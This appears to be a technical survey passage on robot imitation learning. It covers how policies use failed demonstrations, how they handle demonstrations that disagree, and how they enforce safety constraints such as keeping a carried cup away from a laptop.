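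The policy still has to match the successes, so the failures mainly help to determine what the successes don't. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, similarly summarize the 2016 result as saying that adding failed demonstrations can reduce ambiguity about the reward. The original method needs labeled attempts, and someone must choose the features in advance. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts it to neural networks.

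Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but the idea of staying close to successes and away from failures survives. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, apply it directly to how often a policy visits each situation and action:

$$\min_d\; D_{\text{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_{\text{good}}) - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_{\text{bad}})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex if $\alpha \leq 1$, so it has no poor local minimum where training could get stuck. The condition limits how strongly the bad demonstrations count but allows any number of them.

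For a single choice with $\alpha < 1$, the solution is $d \propto (d_{\text{good}}/d_{\text{bad}}^{\,\alpha})^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. If 80% of the good attempts grip the cup firmly and only 20% of the bad ones do, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ the policy grips firmly about 98% of the time. If good and bad attempts pass the lamp on the left equally often, the policy passes it on the left at that same rate. Actions common to both kinds of attempt therefore do no harm here, unlike in the reversed cloning above.

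### Using collisions only to estimate value

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*. They train a value function on both successful and failed runs, but train the policy to imitate only the successful ones. The training gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage, as in the advantage-weighted regression described earlier.

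The collisions still affect the policy indirectly. Suppose some robots crashed in a narrow gap and one got through. The crashes lower the estimated value of entering the gap, so the policy gives less weight to the successful robot's move into it. This doesn't require identifying which actions in the failed runs were mistakes.

The dataset had 200,000 recorded steps, one in ten of them from runs that ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues tested the policies in three simulated rooms:

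| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning on successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Value-weighted imitation, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Value-weighted imitation, successes and collisions mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Collisions used only for the value function | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Mixing in the collisions made the policy worse than leaving them out, but using them only for the value function made it better. The gain over leaving them out was only 1.4 percentage points, and results varied by a few points between trials. However, the method had the lowest collision rate in all three rooms. Collisions also made up only 1.5% of the data in its value updates, so it differed from simple mixing in more than how it used the collisions. On a real wheeled robot and a real four-legged one, the policy reached its goals without colliding, while the others crashed or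 got stuck.

### Modeling failed actions separately

A policy that never trains on failed actions cannot detect when it is about to repeat one. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) therefore propose Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL), which trains one action generator on successful attempts and another on failed attempts. The two generators share the part of the vision-language-action model that processes images and instructions.

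The method suits models that generate an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. At each step, both generators predict the noise to remove, and AFIL combines their predictions:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\text{success}} - \lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{failure}}, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\left(1 - \cos(\epsilon_{\text{success}}, \epsilon_{\text{failure}})\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the strength $\lambda$ of the push away from failure is 0 if the two predictions point in the same direction (cosine 1), 1 if they are at right angles (cosine 0) and 2 if they are opposite (cosine −1). While the arm reaches for the cup, both generators should predict much the same movement, so the push is weak. It becomes stronger when their predictions diverge, for example as one grip starts to slip. The failure generator can therefore train on entire failed attempts, including their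 good parts, without anyone marking where the mistake began.

Zheng and colleagues ran the original policy to collect failures, and a motion planner corrected some of them. The training set for five simulated tasks had 1,500 successes, 1,000 corrected failures and 1,500 uncorrected ones. Average success was 56% with successes only and 70% with corrected failures added. A fixed push away from failure raised it to 74%, and the adaptive push raised it to 80%. More than half of the gain came from the corrections, which are more examples of what to do. The adaptive push also helped without the corrections, raising success from 71% to 81% for lifting a peg and from 39% to 51% for stacking a bowl and a spoon.

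On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, AFIL scored 98.4%, compared with 96.9% for the model it builds on. The difference was much larger when a real robot had to pick up a yellow cube. The same trained model succeeded in 50% of 50 trials without the push and 92% with it, but this test covered only one simple task. Too strong a push can also lower the success rate, which fell from 85% to 76% for stacking simulated cubes at $\alpha = 5$.

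### Rejecting plans that are likely to fail

Some failures come from a poor plan, such as trying to put an object in a drawer before moving the obstacle that is already inside. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces VINE, a system that uses failures to judge plans before the robot moves. Its planner learns from successes and failures, and its controller learns only from successes.

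The planner describes the scene as a list of objects and their relations. It proposes possible next steps, predicts how each would change the scene, and searches through the resulting sequences. The value of a predicted scene $n$ is the probability of reaching the goal before an irrecoverable failure:

$$V(n) = P(\text{goal before failure} \mid n)$$

In training, a scene has a target of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it ends in failure. The target for any other scene comes from the value of the next scene. If the robot grips the cup by the rim in ten attempts, drops it in three and succeeds in seven, the value of that grip is about 0.7. The planner can then choose a grip by the handle with a value of 0.9 instead.

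On a simulated task of inserting plugs into a power strip, VINE succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 48% for π0, the model it builds on. On packing a drawer, VINE succeeded 75% of the time and π0 68%. A version of the planner without failure data scored 50% on the plug task and 66% on the drawer task. That version also ranked plans by the language model's confidence instead of a learned value, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the failure data.

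On a real arm, VINE averaged 63% over four conditions and π0 averaged 48%. Park and colleagues describe the training data for that test as 100 expert demonstrations, so it is unclear whether failures contributed to VINE's higher average. The controller also relies on successes, so a good plan does not help much if the cup slips and the controller has never learned to recover. Adding a monitor that switched plans when the controller became uncertain raised success on unfamiliar drawer tasks from 67.5% to 74%.

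Park and colleagues also trained π0 on successes and failures with the reward as an input. This reduced its success rate to 30% on plugs and 51% on the drawer. *LEAF* (2026) reports similarly limited learning after adding "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to the instructions for another model. With these labels, the good reach in the dropped-cup attempt would be marked as a failure, just like the slip. RECAP also uses labels as an input, but it labels individual actions by their advantage.

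### Choosing which failures to include

Miyamoto and colleagues tested whether some failures are more useful than others. They recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to lift a cube with a simulated arm. Their method gives each demonstration a small set of learned numbers that adjust the network's attention, which is how much the network uses each part of its input. Training increases the difference between the attention patterns of successes and failures. When the robot starts a new attempt, it uses the numbers from the successful demonstration whose first image looks most like the new attempt's first image.

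After training on everything, they ranked the failures by how much their attention patterns differed from those of the successes. They then trained new policies with ten failures from different parts of the ranking:

| Training data | Standard policy | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Successes and all 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| Successes and 10 random failures | 72.8% | 75.8% |
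| Successes and the 10 most similar failures | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Successes and 10 failures from the middle | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Successes and the 10 least similar failures | 70.4% | 71.8% |

Adding all the failures made almost no difference to the standard policy. With Miyamoto and colleagues' method, the most similar failures gave the best result and the least similar the worst. Success rates varied by several points between training runs, so the top two results are too close to separate, but the drop for the least similar failures is clearer. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that a near miss isolates the small difference between success and failure. By that reasoning, an attempt where the cup slips just below the top shelf would be more useful than one where the arm never reaches the cup.

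### When failures help

Failures are most useful when the learner can tell where an attempt went wrong. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) trains a model to keep looking through an image after an early wrong answer. The training penalizes only the wrong answer and leaves the shared steps before it out of the loss. Including those steps made training unstable and lowered performance, which the paper attributes to the steps coming from a different policy. Ye and colleagues recommend that robot datasets record when each failure began, what caused it and whether the robot recovered.

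The moment an error starts also affects whether it can be corrected. For *Learning from Failure* (2026), two people examined 37 failed robot episodes and found that in 8, the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. A correction from that point cannot succeed, but the earlier part of the episode may still show what to avoid.

The learner also needs some successes, or another source of information about what works. *InT* notes that a penalty shows that an attempt was poor but not how to change it. The four failed cup demonstrations rule out a few movements, but almost all the other movements a robot arm can make would also miss the top shelf. The donut method addresses this by assuming that success is close to the failures, but its results in harder tests suggest that this assumption soon stops being enough. *LEAF* points out that failures also take training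 time away from successes when the number of training steps is fixed.

Finally, the data has to cover the situations the robot will get into. In the failures *LEAF* examined, the robot tried unsuccessfully to recover from small errors, possibly because the demonstrations contained few situations like these. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) tested a remedy on two real tasks, stacking blocks and placing a block in a basket. One policy was trained on extra successes from normal starting positions. Another was trained on the same amount of data in which a person took over and finished the task after the robot had missed a grasp, dropped an object or placed it badly. The corrections raised the average success rate by 7 percentage points more than the extra successes did. For the cup, this suggests recording how a person picks it up from where it fell rather than another delivery from the usual start.

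## Learning from demonstrations that disagree with one another

A set of demonstrations can be hard to learn from even if they all reach the goal, as with the two routes around the lamp. Demonstrations differ for at least four reasons, and fixing the problems caused by one can worsen those caused by another.

| Why demonstrations differ | Cup example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A shaky hand moves the cup a few centimeters off course | Average the demonstrations or repair the errors |
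| Different skill | One person grips the cup firmly and another fumbles | Give the better demonstrations more weight |
| Equally good routes | Some people pass the lamp on the left, others on the right | Keep the routes apart or choose one |
| Different goals | Some people want the cup on the middle shelf | Separate the demonstrations by goal, then find out which goal applies |

Recordings rarely show why demonstrations differ. A cup may pass 5 cm further left than usual because the demonstrator's hand shook or because they chose that path.

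### Why averaging hits the lamp

Averaging works well for random error. If four people aim to pass 20 cm to the left of the lamp and each typically misses by 4 cm, the mean of their paths typically misses by 2 cm.

As noted earlier, it fails when half the demonstrations pass 20 cm to the left and half pass 20 cm to the right. Let $a$ be the policy's sideways offset in centimeters, with the lamp at zero. The mean squared error is

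$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-20)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+20)^2 = a^2 + 400$$

The loss is lowest at $a = 0$, where the cup hits the lamp. Passing safely on the right, exactly as two of the demonstrators did, has a loss of 800, twice the minimum. More data with the same split would not change this. If three people passed on the left and one on the right, the loss would be lowest at 10 cm to the left, where the cup could still clip a wide lamp.

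A policy that outputs a single bell curve has the same problem. The best fit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 cm, so about 38% of its attempts come within 10 cm of the lamp's center. Training on absolute error instead gives the median, which is the majority's route when the split is uneven. When the split is even, every offset between the two routes, including zero, has the same loss.

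Another approach is to repair errors instead of averaging them. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, flag recorded situations and actions that look unusual beside their nearest neighbors. They then train models on the unflagged data to reconstruct a flagged action from its situation, or a flagged situation from its action. Their method beat the alternatives on all their tasks, which included robot arms, robot hands and walking. It always flags half of the data because it assumes that at least half is clean. Comparing each action only with its neighbors helps protect rare but essential actions, such as a grasp, but the method might still mistake an unusual route for an error.

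### Policies that keep the routes apart

A mixture policy avoids averaging the routes by outputting several bell curves, each with its own probability. With two curves centered 20 cm to either side of the lamp, each with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the policy would come within 10 cm of the lamp's center less than once in a thousand attempts. But the designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, which is difficult without knowing how many routes the data contains.

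A diffusion policy does not need this number. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, use the gradual noise removal described earlier, with this update at each step:

$$a^{k-1} = \alpha\left(a^k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(o, a^k, k) + z\right)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $a^k$ is the action with $k$ steps of noise removal left, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in that action. $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ control the size of each step, and $z$ is a little fresh noise. The random start helps determine which side of the lamp the action ends up on, and later steps refine the action toward that side.

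The robot also has to stick to its choice. If it chose left or right independently at each of five steps, it would make the same choice every time in only about 6% of attempts. Chi and colleagues therefore generate a whole sequence of actions at once and carry out several before planning again. In the Push-T task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. Their policy learned both routes and kept to one in each attempt, while two older methods favored one side and a third failed to commit to either. Across 15 tasks, diffusion policies improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9%.

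Later evidence suggests that handling several routes does not explain this improvement. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary regression policies the same network designs as flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies. Across 28 benchmarks, the flow policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks, mostly ones that needed high precision. Replacing a flow policy's random choice with the average of 64 samples lowered success on Push-T only from 97% to 95%. If the samples had been split between two sides of the block, averaging them would probably have lowered success more. When the researchers started their policy from a symmetric position in Push-T, all its planned paths went the same way. They attribute the remaining advantage of flow policies to computing an action in several supervised steps, with some noise added in training.

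They also replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. The flow policy's lead over regression shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation among the human demonstrations may still explain part of the original lead.

The usual benchmarks are a weak test of this question. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many distinct actions the demonstrations contain for each situation. The average was between 1.0 and 1.25 on all five simulated benchmarks examined. This fits a result in *Physical AI*, where a version of OpenVLA did about equally well on LIBERO with regression and with diffusion.

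When the routes do differ, regression can fail completely. Datres and colleagues built four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes, and the regression policy never succeeded in any of them. It also failed every attempt on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. One of the more flexible policies learned only one of these ways but succeeded in 85% of attempts. In the lamp example, then, the robot doesn't have to reproduce both routes, as long as it doesn't take the average of the two.

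Flexible policies can still produce bad averages. A flow or diffusion policy turns random numbers into actions, and nearby numbers usually give similar actions. Some numbers between those that lead left and those that lead right may lead into the lamp. Datres and colleagues prove that a generator that gives substantial probability to many widely separated routes must either change very sharply between them or produce some invalid actions. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the generative policies covered nearly all of them but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts.

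### Why bad routes survive too

The same property that lets a diffusion policy keep left and right paths separate also lets it reproduce the laptop crossings cleanly, whereas regression might blur them into some other path. A perfect clone would cross the laptop as often as the demonstrators did.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the task as choosing high-value actions while staying close to the data, not just imitating it. The policy could propose several routes, and a value function that includes the laptop rule could choose among them.

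### Six people demonstrating the same task

The best-known data on this problem comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), usually called robomimic. Six people remotely operated simulated robot arms, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers graded two of the operators as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". One experienced operator recorded another 200 demonstrations. The table shows success rates for fitting a square nut onto a peg, with ordinary behavioral cloning and with a network that remembers recent observations.

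| Demonstrations | Ordinary cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from one expert | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 100 from the "worse" pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from the "better" pair | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| These two sets of 100 combined | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All 300 from the six people | 52.7% | 78.0% |

Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's made ordinary cloning worse but improved the network with memory. Memory may help because recent movements indicate which person's style an attempt is following, so the network can continue in that style instead of mixing several. Each figure is an average of the results from the best version of the policy in each of three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

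*Drifting Field Policy* (2026) notes that all 300 demonstrations for each task were successful, so checking outcomes would not have removed the weaker ones. Less skilled people took longer, and some made mistakes such as missed grasps. Two reinforcement learning methods trained on the same recordings, with a reward for completing the task, succeeded in only 14.0% and 0.7% of attempts at the nut task.

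Two people can follow the same path at different speeds and so record different actions at each moment. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that robots should learn different paths, because these are real strategies, but that differences in speed mostly add noise. Removing the speed differences while keeping the different paths improved performance by 15%, about as much as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. However, a person may slow down because a cup is full, and a method that evens out speeds could remove that caution.

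### Asking people for compatible demonstrations

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, try to prevent conflicts while people are still recording. They start with a policy trained on one skilled person's demonstrations, then score each new action $a$ in a situation $s$ by its compatibility with that policy:

$$M = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s) < \eta \\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

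The base policy is a group of five networks, and novelty is how much their predictions differ. The thresholds $\lambda$ and $\eta$ come from comparing a few compatible and incompatible demonstrations. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an action scores 0.75 if its squared difference from the prediction is 0.1, and 0 if it is 0.4 or more.

If all the base demonstrations pass the lamp on the left, the five networks will predict similar actions there, and a swing to the right will score close to 0. If the cup has fallen behind the lamp, where nobody has recorded a demonstration, the networks' predictions will probably differ. Any action then scores 1, because the policy needs examples there.

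Before recording, each person watches five attempts in the original style. A light turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If too many actions score 0, the system rejects the demonstration, replays its three least compatible parts and shows a similar demonstration from the original set.

Gandhi and colleagues compared policies retrained on demonstrations from people with and without this guidance:

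| Task | Original policy | New demonstrations without guidance | New demonstrations with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a round nut on a peg (simulated, 16 people) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Put a hammer in a drawer (simulated, 4 people) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Slide a fried egg onto a plate (real robot, 4 people) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

On the real robot, five unguided demonstrations per person halved the average success rate. The original demonstrator tilted the pan forward, but some of the new people tilted it sideways. One resulting policy moved sideways and then forward before failing. In the hammer and egg tasks, everyone recorded demonstrations without guidance first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with guidance. In the nut task, people were randomly assigned to record with or without guidance, and the benefit of guidance was smaller.

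Filtering the unguided demonstrations afterwards barely helped in the two simulated tasks, where success rates were 9.7% and 22.0%. Mixture policies with one bell curve per person generally did worse than ordinary networks in the team's tests on earlier recordings. These datasets had at most 100 demonstrations, so they don't show how well flexible policies would perform with more data.

### Guessing which action the person meant

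Counterfactual Behavior Cloning, or Counter-BC, uses existing recordings without any extra labels. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that everyone is trying to show the same behavior and that each recorded action is the intended action plus an error:

$$a = a^* + \epsilon$$

The intended action $a^*$ should therefore be somewhere near the recorded one. For each recorded action, the method considers a set $C(s,a)$ of all actions within a distance $\Delta$, and minimizes

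$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)\in D}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)} -\hat\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s)$$

$\hat\pi_\theta$ is the policy $\pi_\theta$ restricted to the nearby actions and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. The loss is low when the policy concentrates its probability on one action inside the set, even if that isn't the recorded action, and high when it concentrates its probability on an action outside the set. If $\Delta = 0$, the loss is the same as in ordinary behavioral cloning.

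Suppose three people pass the lamp 17, 20 and 23 cm to the left. With $\Delta = 5$ cm, any offset between 18 and 22 cm is within 5 cm of all three, so the policy can learn a single path. Because networks tend to give similar outputs for similar situations, the method also favors smooth behavior over copying every wobble. But if $\Delta$ is too large, the policy can become too simple for the task and do worse than an ordinary clone.

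Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC on demonstrations from 20 people, who controlled three simulated systems and a real robot arm playing air hockey. On average, the air hockey robot hit the puck more often with Counter-BC than with ordinary cloning or either of two methods for imperfect data. On robomimic's task of moving a can, with demonstrations from all six operators, Counter-BC's success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than that of ordinary cloning. Training took about five times as long. All the policies in these comparisons output a single bell curve, so the results don't show how Counter-BC compares with a diffusion policy.

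The method is most limited when several distinct actions are right. Sagheb and Losey expect that a robot shown both ways around an obstacle would probably learn only one, which would be acceptable for the lamp. But the loss also allows the robot to learn to hit the lamp. If the recorded offsets are 20 cm left and 20 cm right and $\Delta$ is 25 cm, the only offsets close enough to both are within 5 cm of the lamp's center, so the simplest behavior that fits both demonstrations is a collision. With $\Delta$ below 20 cm, no offset is close enough to both, but a policy with a single bell curve still has to cover both sides.

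If people have different goals, the assumption that they all intend the same behavior is false. Sagheb and Losey say the method would then probably learn one task and not the other, so someone should first sort the demonstrations by each person's goal.

### Separating demonstrators with different goals

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, do this sorting automatically. They give the policy an extra input $i$, called the intention, and choose its value at random during training. A second network tries to guess $i$ from the policy's behavior. The policy earns the usual adversarial imitation reward plus a bonus:

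$$\lambda_I \log p(i \mid s, a)$$

If there are two intentions and the active one can't be inferred from the behavior, each has a probability of 50%, and the logarithm is −0.69. If the active intention can be inferred with 95% certainty, the logarithm is −0.05. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for behaving differently under each intention, while the imitation reward keeps it close to the demonstrations.

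In one test, a simulated arm learned from a mixture of demonstrations that reached for two different targets. It always went to the same target without the bonus, but once the bonus was added, the intention determined which target it reached. It also learned to reach four targets when the designers specified four intentions, but found only two when it had to discover the number itself. A simulated walker likewise separated running forward, running backward and jumping.

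However, the intention doesn't have to correspond to a goal. When there was only one target, the arm used two intentions to reach it by two different paths. The same method might group the cup demonstrations by shelf (top or middle) or by side of the lamp (left or right). A person would still have to look at the groups to see whether they reflect different goals or just different habits.

### What the stated goal can settle

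A stated goal removes the routes that fail. Together with the laptop rule, it leaves only the four safe demonstrations.

A goal can also resolve a disagreement if it was the reason for the difference. Two drivers may turn opposite ways at the same junction because they have different destinations. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a diffusion policy for driving could represent both left and right turns, but behaved inconsistently in complex city driving when it had no route to follow. A route would tell it which turn applies. Similarly, if each cup recording included the instruction that the person was actually following, "middle shelf" and "top shelf" would be two tasks and not a conflict. (Contradictory examples in a language model's prompt pose a related problem, which a later section covers.)

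Both remaining routes around the lamp satisfy the goal, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. A reward function may still rank one higher for reasons nobody intended. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an 88-step path on the left has a return of 0.413 and a 90-step path on the right has a return of 0.405. A learner that maximizes this return will always go left, even if the person would rather keep the cup away from something on that side.

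The goal also cannot settle a disagreement between people who want different things. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of pouring milk before or after cereal. Both orders lead to the same success state, but people may strongly prefer one. Their system would steer everyone toward the order in the original demonstrations, regardless of who recorded them. Applying the instruction to the three people who chose the middle shelf is just as one-sided, since it discards their demonstrations without showing that their choice was wrong. Treating that choice as a second reward would take it into account, but the robot would then need a rule for combining conflicting rewards.

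## Enforcing a stated constraint when demonstrations take risks

Two of the six successful cup demonstrations cross the laptop. A policy that faithfully imitates the successes will therefore cross it in about one attempt in three, even if it never trains on a failure. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, note more generally that a learner that matches the demonstrator enters situations that the constraints penalize as often as the demonstrator does. Because all the recordings share one instruction, the constraint has to be added separately, either to the training problem or to the robot's control loop.

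### An average limit and a limit at every step

One formulation minimizes the imitation loss subject to a limit on expected cost:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{BC}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Here $c$ is zero for permitted behavior and positive for violations, and $d$ is the allowance. Suppose $c$ sums to 1 over an attempt that crosses the laptop, and $d$ is 0.05. The policy that best fits the six successes then crosses the laptop in 5% of attempts and takes each safe route in 47.5%. It uses the whole allowance because the successes it imitates include crossings.

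A limit on the average also guarantees little about any single attempt. If $c$ counts seconds above the laptop and the limit is 0.1, the limit is met when every attempt passes over a corner for a tenth of a second, but also when one attempt in twenty hovers there for two seconds and the rest avoid the laptop entirely.

The stricter formulation limits the action in every situation:

$$\pi_\theta(s) \in C(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

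$C(s)$ is the set of safe actions in situation $s$. A policy that always chooses from this set never breaks the constraint, provided it starts in a safe situation and the model used to determine $C(s)$ is correct.

Working out $C(s)$ requires looking ahead. If the cup moves at 50 cm per second and the arm can slow it by 250 cm per second every second, it needs 5 cm to stop. A cup heading for the laptop from 3 cm away has not broken the rule yet, but no action can prevent the violation. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) therefore count a situation as safe only if some sequence of actions can obey the limits indefinitely. An action is safe if it leads to another safe situation.

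### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest mechanism adds a weighted penalty for violations to the imitation loss. Suppose the cup must stay 10 cm from the laptop, a demonstrator passed at 6 cm, and the policy chooses a distance $a$. With a squared penalty, training minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-6)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(10-a,\,0)^2$$

The minimum is at $a = (6+10\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 8 cm for $\lambda = 1$, 9.6 cm for $\lambda = 9$ and 9.96 cm for $\lambda = 99$. No finite weight gets the cup to 10 cm, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero there while the imitation loss still pulls the cup toward 6 cm. Cao and Borrelli prove that this bias occurs whenever the constraint conflicts with the imitation loss.

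A designer can compensate by asking for 11 cm instead of 10. But a large weight also requires small training steps, which slow learning. In Cao and Borrelli's test on a simple control problem, 49% of episodes left the permitted range at a weight of 10, 10% at 100 and 1% at 1,000. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 also moved the policy's plans further from the best permitted ones.

A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight automatically. After each round of training, it changes according to how far the expected cost $J_C$ is from its limit:

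$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy crosses the laptop in 33% of attempts, because the limit is 5%. It falls if crossings drop below 5%. In the three-route example, the multiplier settles at about 6.

The multiplier makes the penalty proportional to the size of the violation rather than to its square, so the penalty's gradient doesn't vanish at the limit. In the distance example, a penalty of 4 per centimeter exactly balances the imitation loss at 10 cm. In practice the balance is harder to find. Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that the multiplier can oscillate, that the result depends on its starting value, and that the final policy satisfies the constraints only softly.

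Enforcing the constraint also requires measuring $J_C$, either by letting the policy make attempts, some of which will cross the laptop, or by relying on a model to predict those attempts.

### A rule written in logic

A penalty needs a number measuring how badly a movement breaks the rule. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute this number from a logical formula of the kind used earlier to score demonstrations, but they use the formula to change the movement itself.

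The loss for a simple comparison is the amount by which it fails, or zero if it holds. As before, "always" takes the largest loss at any moment and "eventually" takes the smallest. Suppose the cup's distance from the laptop is 30, 18, 4 and 25 cm at four moments. The loss for "always at least 10 cm away" is 6, because the cup is 6 cm too close at the third moment. If the cup comes close enough to the top shelf at any moment, the loss for "eventually at the shelf" is zero.

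Ordinary maximum and minimum functions have abrupt changes in slope, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replace them with smooth versions such as

$$\text{max}^{\gamma}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma \ln \sum_i e^{x_i/\gamma}$$

As $\gamma$ approaches zero, a value of zero for the formula's loss guarantees that the movement satisfies the formula. The full training loss is the imitation loss plus a constant times the formula's loss, so it is still a weighted penalty and has the same bias.

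They tested four rules on randomly generated curves in two dimensions. When the rule was to avoid an obstacle, the constraint loss fell from 0.0695 to 0.0003, while the imitation loss rose from 0.0046 to 0.0127. When the rule was a speed limit, the constraint loss fell only from 0.0098 to 0.0090, so the limit remained largely unsatisfied.

These figures are for situations in the training data. To improve results in other situations, the method searches near each training example for a starting situation in which the policy breaks the rule as badly as possible, then trains on it. On new curves, the loss for obstacle avoidance was 0.0605 when training without the rule, 0.0272 with the rule, and 0.0192 with the rule and this search, so the rule carried over only in part.

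The formula also has to express what the person means. In one test, people remotely operated a real robot arm to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container, and often tipped the cup too early. Innes and Ramamoorthy added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". The robot then mostly moved the cup close to the container earlier, rather than holding it level for longer as one might expect. Moving earlier also satisfies the rule and stays closer to the demonstration. This was harmless with ducks, but a written constraint, like a stated goal, can allow solutions that nobody had in mind.

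### Moving actions onto the safe set during training

Cao and Borrelli avoid the weighted sum by alternating two kinds of training step. One step reduces the imitation loss. Several safety steps then follow, each of which finds the safe action closest to the policy's current action (its projection onto the safe set) and trains the network toward it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\|\pi_\theta(s_i) - \hat u_i\right\|^2, \qquad \hat u_i = \Pi_{C(s_i)}\left(\pi_\theta(s_i)\right)$$

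$\Pi$ is the projection. The method recalculates it before every safety step and uses it as a fixed target during that step. Suppose an imitation step leaves the cup passing at 9 cm and each safety step halves the gap to 10 cm. The distance becomes 9.5 cm, then 9.75 and 9.875, so more safety steps bring it closer to 10 cm without any change to the imitation loss.

The test used a simulated race car and an expert controller that drove fast but broke the limits, such as the edge of the track, in about a quarter of episodes. An episode counts as a violation if the car breaks a limit at least once.

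| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with a run-time filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Clone of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Clone of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Multiplier, better of two versions | 12.8% | 5.178 s |
| Projection during training | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The clone of the filtered expert shows that correcting the demonstrations in advance is not enough to enforce the constraint. Corrected actions often lie right on the limit, so a network that copies them with small errors may land on either side of it. The safety steps correct only the errors that fall outside the limit.

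The method must be able to compute the closest safe action, and its theory assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, with no gaps. A laptop in the middle of the table makes a gap. For a path straight over the laptop's center, the nearest safe paths on the left and right are equally close, so small changes in the situation could switch the target from one side to the other.

The guarantee also covers only the training situations, and even there it holds only if the safety steps change the actions that need correcting. In the racing test, only 6% to 7.5% of the situations needed a correction, and about nine tenths of the change from each block of safety steps fell on situations that needed none. Cao and Borrelli conclude that the improvement came mainly from the training data. The learner drove during training, and the expert supplied the actions to imitate in the situations it reached,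 so a safer learner reached situations where the expert's actions were safer too.

To check this, they trained ordinary clones on data collected in earlier runs. The clones had violations in 3.6% of episodes when the data came from a run with safety steps, compared with 30.6% when it came from a run without them. The method might therefore help much less with only ten fixed recordings of cups and no expert to ask.

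### Checking each action at run time

A run-time filter checks the trained policy's actions as the robot moves and replaces any unsafe action with the closest safe one, without changing the policy itself. In the racing test, an action counted as safe if, in a 15-step prediction, the car could take it and then brake and steer toward the center line without leaving the track.

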